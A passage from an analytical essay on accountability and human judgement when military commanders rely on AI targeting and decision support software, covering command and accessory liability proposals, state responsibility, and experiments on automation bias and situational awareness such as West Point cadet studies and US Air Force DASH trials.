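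Warnings like this combine complaints that call for different remedies. Human Rights Watch, which concentrates on lost information, argues that officers who cannot see how unreliable an output is must judge whether an attack is lawful from information they cannot test. The cause may be a model that nobody can interpret, but Human Rights Watch also lists missing information about the data, complicated interactions between components, military and commercial secrecy, and poor documentation or training. In the warehouse case, the commander needed a date that the system had stored but did not show. An armed force could correct that without explaining how the model works.

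Officers may also have the information but no time to use it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that some of this time pressure is inherent in the situation. A nuclear missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but officers would then have to make sure that the warning was not false, which could use up the time gained. In other cases superiors create the time pressure by expecting staff to approve targets as fast as the software proposes them, as anonymous Israeli sources have described in Gaza. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot use time pressure it created to excuse a failure to take precautions. Blaming the analyst would be particularly unfair in such a case, because the superior chose the pace.

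Amoroso and colleagues propose extending meaningful human control, a standard that campaigners developed for autonomous weapons, to software that only advises. People would have to be able to judge whether the system's picture of the situation is true, form a considered view of its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it and filter out bad advice. Without these conditions, they write, an armed force has only a "procedural façade of control". The warehouse commander would not have met the first condition. However, Amoroso and colleagues do not specify how sure people must be that the picture is true. If they must be almost certain, many wartime decisions made without AI would also fail the test.

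In *Transcending weapon systems*, an article on the ICRC's blog, Klaus adds that staff officers who let software assess reports and draft plans get less practice at these tasks and may lose the skill to take over when the software fails. Elish makes a similar point about flight 447, whose two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Some accounts treat this as a main reason they did not perform the standard stall recovery.

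Klaus also expects social pressure. Once a headquarters gets used to the software's speed, an officer who stops to check a result holds everyone up, and colleagues may respond with impatience or even bullying. Amoroso and colleagues describe a motive of self-interest, in which an officer who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, while one who goes along with it can hope to blame the machine. If Elish is right that the public often blames the nearest person anyway, that hope may be mistaken. Even so, an officer who expects to share the blame with the software has a reason not to contradict it.

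### Commanders have always relied on summaries

Defenders of the old rule can reply that none of this is new, since commanders have always approved attacks based on summaries they could not check. Matthias himself notes that people cannot look into each other's heads, and rely on examinations and other tests to find out what others know. If it was fair to hold a commander responsible for trusting a staff officer, it should also be fair to hold a commander responsible for trusting software that engineers have tested.

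This is a good answer to the complaint about information for commanders, who never had the raw data and so have not lost it. In the warehouse case, the change was below the commander, because nobody else in the headquarters had read the old entry either. That is a real loss, but a careless human staff could have passed on the same entry, and an armed force can prevent the loss by requiring someone to open the original record.

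The pressure to agree is also much older than AI. Junior officers have always had reason to hesitate before contradicting a confident general, and the colleagues who bully a cautious officer in Klaus's example are human. Software may increase this pressure by making a guess look like a measurement, but critics would need evidence that people object less often to a score than to a superior. Experiments on automation bias are relevant, though most test individuals rather than a staff with ranks and careers.

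Lack of time is harder to dismiss. Commanders could reasonably trust a summary partly because they could stop and ask about it. They cannot do that if recommendations arrive faster than anybody can ask questions. Even a rushed human staff could produce only so many nominations in a day, which limited how many its superiors had to judge. Software removes that limit, but an armed force can restore one by capping nominations per reviewer, so the loss is serious only where there is no cap.

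The reply is weakest against the argument about loss of skill, because it depends on commanders having that skill. Many commanders wrote such summaries as junior officers. They learned to recognise a thin report and to know which sources tend to be out of date, which helps them judge a summary whose sources they never see. Officers who have only ever approved the software's summaries will not have this experience. Klaus predicts this loss but offers no measurements of it, and a pilot's reflexes in a stall are only a rough guide to an officer's judgement of intelligence. If the prediction is right, the damage will be slow to appear. Many of today's senior officers learned to assess reports before the software arrived, so a system may look safe for years because they still catch its mistakes.

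## The view that responsibility should be spread beyond the commander

The commander in the warehouse case approved one strike. The designer's decision to give old database entries full weight affected every headquarters using the software, and the officer who bought the software accepted that decision for the whole armed force. Some lawyers conclude that such designers and buyers should also answer for the deaths, and a few would make them criminally liable.

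Private companies make many of these early decisions. In March 2026 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from labeling the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, takes the dispute as evidence that private designers now help set the conditions under which militaries use force, and asks who bears criminal responsibility for the consequences.

### Software as a digital subordinate

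Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, start from a case much like the warehouse. Software flags a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat and activity. Missiles hit it within minutes, but it turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. Scharf and Bazzy turn to superior responsibility to find someone a court could convict, because it does not require actual knowledge of the crime. They propose that courts treat a decision support system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it.

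Commanders have a duty to train their subordinates, intervene when those subordinates are about to break the law and discipline them afterwards. Scharf and Bazzy adapt each duty to software. The duty to train becomes a duty to design the system to respect the rules that protect civilians, test it under controlled conditions and correct its errors and biases. In the warehouse case, a test that included buildings whose use had changed would have exposed the problem with old entries.

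To intervene, a commander needs to monitor the system while it runs and be able to override or stop it. Scharf and Bazzy admit that this is hard when the system is fast and nobody can explain its output. They add that commanders must look for information that is reasonably available and may not simply accept assurances. The date of the warehouse entry was reasonably available, since anyone who opened the file could see it.

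The commander's duty to punish changes the most, because nobody can discipline software. Investigators would use the system's records to trace the error, and the people who designed, deployed or supervised the system would face punishment.

Because the people who set a system's thresholds help to choose its targets, Scharf and Bazzy also count developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each in charge of a different layer of the system. After the warehouse strike, a prosecutor could charge the designer for the weight given to old entries, the procurement officer for buying the software without adequate tests, the analyst for confirming the target without opening the record, and the commander for not asking how old the record was. The prosecutor would have to prove that each of them should have known the system might cause an unlawful attack and failed to take reasonable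 measures, but not that anyone meant to kill civilians or knew they were there.

### Control over people and control over a tool

In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) argues that existing law does not allow this. Her paper is about autonomous weapons, but most of her argument concerns what a subordinate is.

Superior responsibility requires effective control over the people who commit the crime. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) later acquitted, the trial judges listed signs of such control. These included the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to promote or discipline members of the force, to start investigations and to represent the force in negotiations. Several of these signs make sense only between people, but others could apply to a machine, since a commander can deploy or withdraw a weapon. The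 lawyers Buchan and Tsagourias argue on this basis that control over an autonomous weapon replicates command. Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, yet nobody calls an ordinary weapon a subordinate. In her view, control over a weapon is control over a tool and differs in kind from control over people.

Training and delegation also depend on subordinates being responsible for their actions. Officers who train soldiers rely on their common sense and basic morality to apply general rules in situations the training did not cover, and on the threat of punishment if common sense and morality fail. Officers can pass authority down the chain of command because the person who receives it can also bear responsibility for how they use it.

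Spadaro also argues that the subordinate's crime must include a mental element, such as intent, which a machine cannot have. Buchan and Tsagourias think the outward act is enough, because a superior can be liable even if the soldier escapes punishment, for instance because of diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the intent. A superior also cannot punish a machine, and Spadaro finds no effective control without that power, and so no superior-subordinate relationship. Changing the doctrine would not solve the problem, because it would make people liable merely for being nominally in control, against the principle that there is no punishment without fault.

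With decision support, the point about control matters less in practice, because the chain already contains human subordinates. The warehouse commander can train, order and discipline the analyst, so there is a superior without pretending that the software is a soldier. That pretence is also harder to defend here than with an autonomous weapon. The weapon at least carries out the attack, but the warehouse software only put a building fourth on a list, so it did not perform even the outward act that would satisfy Buchan and Tsagourias.

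Spadaro's point about the underlying crime applies as strongly to decision support as to weapons. Everyone who handled the warehouse nomination was honestly mistaken, so adding more people to the chain does not create an underlying crime.

After the first bad strike, however, officers can hardly plead ignorance, as Heller also argued. Spadaro thinks a superior who has learned of the fault might even have to suspend use of the system until engineers have corrected it. If the headquarters kept the old setting after the warehouse strike, and an analyst who knew about the fault confirmed another outdated target, the prosecutor would have a human subordinate, a possible crime and a superior with reason to know. The prosecutor could then rely on the existing doctrine without treating the system as a digital subordinate.

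### Developers and buyers as accessories

Scharf and Bazzy argue that the designer and the procurement officer could also be prosecuted as accessories to a war crime. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. International courts have resisted strict liability for serious crimes, and adopting it would require a new treaty at a time when governments are reluctant to sign one. Scharf and Bazzy also reject Williams and Westlake's attempt to establish strict liability through joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that can hold members of a criminal plan responsible for further crimes they could have foreseen. Critics call the doctrine's widest form "guilt by association". The United Nations-backed court in Cambodia refused to apply that form, and the ICC has never used it.

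Scharf and Bazzy base their own model on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel commander. In 2014 the ICC convicted him as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied the attackers with weapons, knowing that crimes were likely, but had not carried out the killings himself. Scharf and Bazzy compare targeting software to those weapons. In their view, a person who knowingly deploys a system with known or reasonably foreseeable risks could be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

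The comparison is weak on the point most important to the warehouse case, because Katanga helped a group with a common criminal purpose. The judges applied the article of the ICC's treaty that covers contributions to such groups. The headquarters staff had no criminal purpose, and the software could not have one. Scharf and Bazzy also describe the required state of mind inconsistently. At some points the accessory must know of the risk, and at others it is enough that they should have known. The second version comes close to the foreseeability test that made joint criminal enterprise so controversial. The ICC's appeals judges apply a much stricter standard, which Spadaro reports as virtual certainty that the result will occur, unless the definition of the particular crime sets a different requirement.

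Suppose a tester had told the designer that 40 out of 100 entries more than five years old were wrong, and the designer delivered the software unchanged. The prosecutor could prove that the designer knew about the risk. But the designer could claim to have expected the mistakes to be caught by the analyst who was supposed to check every nomination, which would make a conviction harder. The analyst would reply that the armed force was supposed to have tested the software.

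If the law requires knowledge, a procurement officer who never asked for the test results is safer from liability than one who read them. Scharf and Bazzy say that accessory liability would remove this incentive to stay ignorant, but it would do so only if it also covered people who should have known. Their proposal therefore depends on courts accepting that looser standard.

Prosecuting developers raises further problems. Spadaro explains that a prosecutor would have to show that the law of war already applied to the developer's conduct, that the work was connected to the armed conflict and that it caused the crime. This could be difficult because a developer may finish the software years before the war begins.

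Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes a different approach, proposed by the international lawyer Paola Gaeta, in which a person can commit a crime through an autonomous weapon that serves as an "unwitting intermediary". With decision support, the intermediary could be human. If an engineer planted a false entry in the database so that the commander would bomb the charity, the engineer would have used the commander as a tool, and it would be natural to treat the engineer as the murderer. This approach works well for sabotage, but it does not cover the designer in the warehouse case, who was at worst careless.

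### A presumption of recklessness

Karen Cho's *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (2026) keeps the commander as the main defendant but changes what the prosecutor has to prove. It proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" for commanders who authorise high-risk decision support systems or fail to prevent their use. A system is high-risk if it foreseeably creates a significant risk of unlawful harm. Commanders are liable unless they can show due diligence in deploying the system.

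Roughly, a person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it without justification. In an ordinary trial over the warehouse, the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander was aware that old entries could be wrong. That is very difficult, since logs do not record thoughts and the armed force may keep them secret. Under Cho's rule, the prosecutor would instead prove that the system was high-risk, that the commander authorised its use and that it contributed to an unlawful attack. The commander would then have to produce evidence of reasonable care. Cho reasons that opaque software puts the evidence out of the prosecutor's reach, so the burden should move to the people with authority over the system.

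What would count as due diligence? Measures that international courts already expect of commanders give some idea. Spadaro lists training subordinates, obtaining reports on whether operations were lawful, giving orders that bring practice into line with the law, and planning operations so that crimes are less likely. For the warehouse software, the commander might produce:

- test results from conditions similar to those in the town, including a test with outdated records
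- an order that analysts open the original of any entry more than a year old
- training records showing that the analysts knew about the system's faults
- reports of earlier mistakes, with evidence that somebody had acted on them

If the commander had given such an order and the analyst had ignored it that day, the evidence would probably rebut the presumption, but a manufacturer's brochure would not. The commander in the case described had only a one-page summary to show and would probably lose.

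Some commanders could not produce such evidence however careful they were. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes armed forces for deploying decision support systems without transparent testing. An officer who cannot get the test results would have to refuse the system or risk prosecution. Cho's rule might then pressure the armed force to release the results, but it might equally punish a junior commander for a ministry's secrecy.

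The most serious objection to Cho's presumption is that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the ICC, requires the prosecutor to prove guilt and gives the accused a right not to face "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". The ICC probably could not apply Cho's presumption unless the treaty were amended. Calling the burden evidentiary does not avoid the problem, because the treaty also rules out an onus of rebuttal. Cho considers the presumption consistent with fault-based liability, since a careful commander can escape it. But a careful commander who kept poor records could still go to prison, which is the kind of mistake the presumption of innocence exists to prevent.

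A commander's recklessness may not be enough for a conviction. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) critically examines the claim that international tribunals' rulings have made recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general. If that claim is wrong, a court could presume a commander was reckless and still have to acquit.

A national legislature could pursue Cho's aim and leave the burden of proof unchanged by making it an offence to deploy a high-risk system without testing it or without keeping records of the checks. The prosecutor would then prove that the tests or records were missing, which is much easier than proving what the commander thought. The penalty would have to be lower, because the crime would be negligence in running a headquarters, not the killing of thirty civilians.

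### What the state answers for

These proposals all focus on convicting an individual, and *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* points out that much of the wider debate does too. International law also holds states responsible. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) call state responsibility the baseline for violations of the law of war. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, as the conduct of its armed forces is. State responsibility does not generally require that any individual was at fault, although a particular obligation may.

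Bo and colleagues trace these obligations from a system's design to its use. Some restrict attacks directly, such as the ban on targeting civilians. Others, such as the duties to train soldiers and provide legal advice, make compliance possible. These also apply in peacetime, so a state can break the law years before the first strike. Khachatryan notes in an essay on military AI that the UN General Assembly took a similar approach in a December 2024 resolution, which affirms that humanitarian law applies at every stage of a system's life. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* applies the idea to decision support and proposes building accountability into the design, the targeting process and the legal review.

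In the warehouse case, this approach extends responsibility to whoever should have updated the database when the militia left and whoever should have arranged for the civil affairs office to see nominations in its area. The other proposals overlook these people. A prosecutor would struggle to convict either of them, but their omissions are part of how the state conducted its attack.

Those who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Spadaro points out that breaking this rule is not in itself an international crime, but can make the state responsible. State responsibility fits the warehouse strike better than any of the criminal proposals. The relatives would need to show that the armed force could feasibly have checked what the building was but failed to. They would not have to identify the guilty officer. Their case would be helped by the fact that a civil affairs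 officer in the same building knew the charity's director. The state could still argue that no reasonable headquarters would have checked further with an hour to go.

The state must pay compensation and stop the violation if it is continuing. However, claims under these rules are mostly brought by one state against another, and many states have not accepted the jurisdiction of a court that could hear them. Compensation paid by the state also does not penalize the individuals in the headquarters. Bo and colleagues therefore treat state and individual responsibility as complementary, and both can arise from the same attack. They also warn that with so many people involved, it may be difficult to establish when and where a breach occurred, and they recommend that states decide in advance who should do what.

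### Whether shared responsibility becomes weaker

Defenders of the old rule can reply that if the designer, the buyer, the analyst and the commander are all responsible, each can blame the others. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands: when enough people contribute to a harm, "no single actor will have contributed enough to the action to be blamed".

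The reply is mistaken in principle, because holding one person responsible need not reduce another's responsibility. If two people plan a murder together, each is responsible for the whole murder. Even Filler, who holds the commander ultimately responsible, also holds developers responsible.

Oimann and Salatino (2025), researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, compared the theory of command responsibility for autonomous weapons with psychological experiments and concluded that it works better in theory than in practice. Some results support the theory, including those of Kneer and Christen, who gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States a story about a war crime by an autonomous aircraft. Japanese participants held the commander as responsible as when a human pilot committed the crime, while German and American participants held the commander more responsible.

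But in all these countries the commander who sent the machine got less blame than the human pilot who committed the same crime. Oimann and Salatino infer that part of the responsibility disappears when a machine takes the pilot's place. They also report an objection from the philosophers Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who see no reason to expect the same total blame in both cases, because an accident may deserve less blame than a murder.

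Other experiments measured how responsible commanders feel. In a 2018 study by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. Participants estimated the time between an action and its effect, which people judge to be shorter when they feel they caused the effect. By this measure, agents felt less in control when they followed orders, and commanders felt less in control when someone else gave the shock. In a later brain-scan study, people who freely chose what to order showed less activity in areas linked to empathy than people who freely chose and acted themselves.

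Ordering a shock in a laboratory is very different from approving a military target, and a weaker feeling of control does not prove that anyone checks less carefully. Still, the results suggest that hierarchy weakens the sense of responsibility even without software. In the later study, commanders rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person, so a machine may not weaken that sense further.

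Oimann and Salatino warn that calling a machine a "subordinate" may encourage superiors to treat it as a scapegoat and to hand over more tasks because they expect to escape punishment. This counts against the language of Scharf and Bazzy, who want people to take the blame. Oimann and Salatino still do not reject command responsibility for AI, because courts already convict superiors who did not feel responsible, and people's feelings do not determine their duties to others.

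The risk of diluting responsibility depends a good deal on what each person has to answer for. If the designer must test how the software handles old entries and the analyst must open the original record, they have different jobs, and a failure by one does not excuse the other. If they merely share responsibility for "the strike", each can blame the other.

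## Experiments on what people notice when a system advises them

Critics who say that officers still take the blame but lose situational awareness are claiming that people who get advice from software know less than they would without it. Researchers can test this by giving people a task, providing software advice to only some of them, and comparing what the two groups notice. They have run such experiments for years in medicine and aviation, but rarely with soldiers.

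Researchers also study algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject a correct recommendation in favour of their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

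### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Kahn and her co-authors looked for both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, where the U.S. Army trains many of its officers. In May 2025 the cadets classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. Every aircraft was partly obscured, and in the harder rounds one of the three features could be completely hidden.

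After answering, the cadet usually got a second opinion, labeled on screen as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was right. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). That study found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident, rather than falling steadily as people learn more about AI. The cadets already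 knew more about AI than the people surveyed. About 14 per cent of them answered both questions in a short AI quiz correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 adults (about 0.3 per cent).

In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These totals include trials where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The margins of error are fairly wide (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 for the civilians) but do not overlap.

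The figures for algorithm aversion are more surprising and less reliable. Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure seems too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

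The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to listen more to a tested adviser. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting a system because of its label is safe only to the extent that the label is accurate. The warehouse commander also had a reassuring label, a 91 per cent confidence score.

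Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training made the difference. The surveys were three years apart, during which AI tools became far more common. The cadets were mostly men and the civilians mostly women. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who were hardly doing better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores deals with part of this problem, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

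The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The warehouse analyst's mistake was closer to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

### How many errors a reviewer lets through

A difference of ten percentage points matters a good deal when a headquarters handles many recommendations. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors misses 8, while one who catches 20 per cent misses 16.

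Both reviewers could claim that a human approved every target. If they accept all 180 correct recommendations, the careful reviewer makes the right decision in 192 of 200 cases (96 per cent) and the careless one in 184 (92 per cent). A superior who saw only these high scores might not realise that the careless reviewer passes twice as many wrong targets as the careful one.

More accurate software does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past a reviewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers halve the system's errors, from 20 in 200 to 10. If the careful reviewer comes to trust the system and now catches only 20 per cent of them, 8 errors get through, as many as before.

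A second reviewer who caught 60 per cent of the remaining 8 errors would leave about 3. This only works if the second reviewer can see something the first one missed, which the legal adviser in the warehouse case could not.

A reviewer who catches errors by rejecting more of everything also loses good recommendations. Such a reviewer might stop 12 of the 20 errors but reject a quarter of the good recommendations, 45 in all. Many of those rejections may be tolerable when the recommendation is to attack, because a headquarters can often look at the target again later. But rejecting a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian, as on the *Vincennes*, can kill everyone on the aircraft.

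If the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent applied to the warehouse analyst, fewer than 2 errors in 20 would get through. But the cadets could see the aircraft, while the analyst could not see inside the lorries.

### Measuring what people know

Whether people change their answers shows how much they rely on advice, but not what they understand about the situation. To measure that understanding, researchers often pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask where the nearest hostile ship is, what it is doing and where it will be in five minutes. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Endsley developed this method, and the questions can cover all three of her levels of awareness. The National Academies consider such objective measures well established, but consider the mental models that team members share quite difficult to measure.

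The pause interrupts the work, and people may start memorising whatever they expect the researcher to ask about. It also penalises a person who does not remember a fact but knows which screen shows it. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on, ask their questions and time the answers.

A cheaper method is to have people rate their own awareness afterwards. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, they rate how demanding the situation was (D), how much attention they could supply (S) and how well they understood it (U). The usual formula is

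awareness = U − (D − S)

Someone who gives 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. All three numbers are the person's own ratings, so someone who feels in control of a situation they have completely misunderstood can get a high score. The warehouse commander, who had a clear one-page summary, might have scored very high.

Performance is also an unreliable substitute for awareness. People who follow good advice can get the right result without knowing why, and even a perfect understanding of a situation may not help someone who lacks the time or equipment to act on it. Endsley found, from many studies taken together, that awareness tends to predict performance, but a good result in a given case does not prove good awareness, least of all when software did much of the work.

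A Canadian study shows how far apart these measures can be even without AI. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), 35 people, mostly students, watched simulated shipping. In each 12-minute scenario they classified 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting how many of seven warning signs each vessel showed, such as switching off its identification signal. Up to two signs meant friendly, three or four uncertain, and five or more suspect. The signs changed twice during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

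Participants classified about 81 per cent of the vessels correctly. After each scenario they answered true-or-false questions about what had happened, and got only 57 to 67 per cent right, when guessing would have given them 50. They were more confident in these answers than their scores justified. They got 59 per cent of the awareness questions right in the scenario with the best classification (85 per cent) and 67 per cent in the one with the worst (77 per cent). The differences in awareness were small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that people best understood the scenario they handled best.

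One explanation is that the task required little understanding of the situation. A participant could count five warning signs and click "suspect" without working out who was trying to blockade whom. The questions also came at the end, so some participants may have known the answers earlier and forgotten them.

Schulze and colleagues designed this study as a baseline, so participants received no advice from AI. In the next phase, a program called Cognitive Shadow, which learns to imitate experts' decisions, will recommend a category for each vessel. A further phase will add the program's estimate of its own reliability. The baseline awareness scores may limit what can be learned from these later phases, because they were already so close to chance that they have little room to fall. A small drop would therefore not prove that the program does little harm. Participants have plenty of room to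 improve at finding threats, since they correctly labelled only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect vessels and tended to place the rest in a less threatening category.

### A control room with and without advice

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people running a simulated formaldehyde plant with and without AI. The 47 participants, all students, had to deal with faults such as a failure of the nitrogen supply that maintains pressure in a tank. Everyone had the emergency procedures on screen. About half also had an AI panel that predicted the fault, sometimes before the alarm sounded, named its cause and recommended steps, including the exact setting for a control.

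The group with the panel reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. It also scored lower on both measures of awareness, a self-rating based on SART and a set of questions about monitoring, planning and intervening. Eye-tracking suggests that awareness was lower because, during critical alarms, students with the panel looked mainly at its suggestions and the controls, and less at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the diagrams that show how each part of the plant is working. This is efficient when the panel's suggestions are right, but it leaves the operator having looked at less of the evidence that could reveal a wrong one.

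This looks like the pattern the critics describe, but the study is weak support for them. Abbas and colleagues contradict themselves on the main results. They report better overall performance without AI in their detailed comparison, but better performance with AI in their discussion. They write in the abstract that awareness increased, but in both the comparison and the discussion that it was lower. The plant's final recovery was nearly the same in both groups. They compare averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

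The SART score also has a problem. The formula that Abbas and colleagues print is demand minus supply, with no separate term for understanding. If they calculated it that way, the score would fall whenever the task felt easier, and the AI group did find it easier. Results from the other questionnaire also suggest lower awareness, so the drop may be real, but a better study is needed to confirm it.

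Within the AI group, awareness scores were higher among students who followed the panel's settings more closely and among those who felt they understood the system. Good advice may have helped these students see what was happening, or students who already understood the plant may have been able to tell that the advice was good. Either way, relying on a system does not always mean losing track of the situation. The benefits were smallest when alarms accumulated, which is when operators most need help. The students then found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the panel precisely.

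### Speed and errors in the Air Force trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI advice on serving personnel in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. For these experiments, software companies build tools in Las Vegas for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Air Force psychologist Elizabeth Frost says in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL* that average decision time fell to about a seventh in the first trial.

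In the second trial, in July 2025, crews had to choose an aircraft and a weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. An official account, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports a much larger difference, with the software producing 30 times as many options. Claude added that some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it proposed an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud.

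The software produced the options in eight seconds, but that does not include the time needed to check them. A crew checks much of a plan while working it out by hand, but when it receives ten finished plans, it still has to find out which ones would work. If each plan took two minutes to check, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew needed to make three of its own. The crew could save time by checking only the plan it liked best, but it might like that plan because of something the software got wrong.

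In the third trial, in September 2025, the AI tools drew up plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account. Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

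Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) why it was not a fair contest. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems. Most participants knew air operations, but the tasks included electronic warfare and protecting a disabled ship, and one participant had only two years' training. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour for the problems, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them. The 97 per cent figure is for one of several tools, and Ohlund said none was ready for operational use.

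The trial's simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent without showing that it would detect the kind of cloud that caused problems in July.

Even so, software that plans this well under pressure would be very useful to a headquarters, and its remaining errors would be hard to catch. At 97 per cent, about one plan in every 33 would be bad. According to Lyell and Coiera, such consistent accuracy makes people stop checking. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and used it as a starting point. A crew that has to finish a plan itself must understand at least part of it, so a slightly incomplete plan may keep people more alert than a polished one.

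A follow-up in May 2026 combined several tools, so that the software identified an object, matched forces to it and proposed plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, the team completed five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. If people still catch the same share of errors, they will miss five times as many when they handle five times as many taskings. Ohlund said analysts were still working on the data.

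ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on workload in a later trial. Frost said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. It would also help to know how operators use those resources, since the students in the control room had less to do but their scores indicated that they also knew less. The Air Force's headline figures cover speed, the number of options and the quality of plans. A commander deciding how far to rely on such a tool would also need to know how many of its bad plans the crews caught.

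### Whether explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining how the software reached its answer helps people notice errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

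The warehouse case shows how a true explanation could do this. If the screen had displayed "matches a known weapons store in the database" as the explanation for the score, the analyst would probably have felt more confident. If the explanation had been "database entry last updated six years ago", the analyst would have known what to check and had a reason to pick up the phone.

Another approach is to show people more of the situation without explaining the software. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* with 90 online participants, who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw charts of the proposed flight path. Some participants also saw background information on satellites, dust storms and the spacecraft's angle of entry, and some of that group had to answer questions about it. Participants made a decision,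 learned what the AI recommended and could then change their minds.

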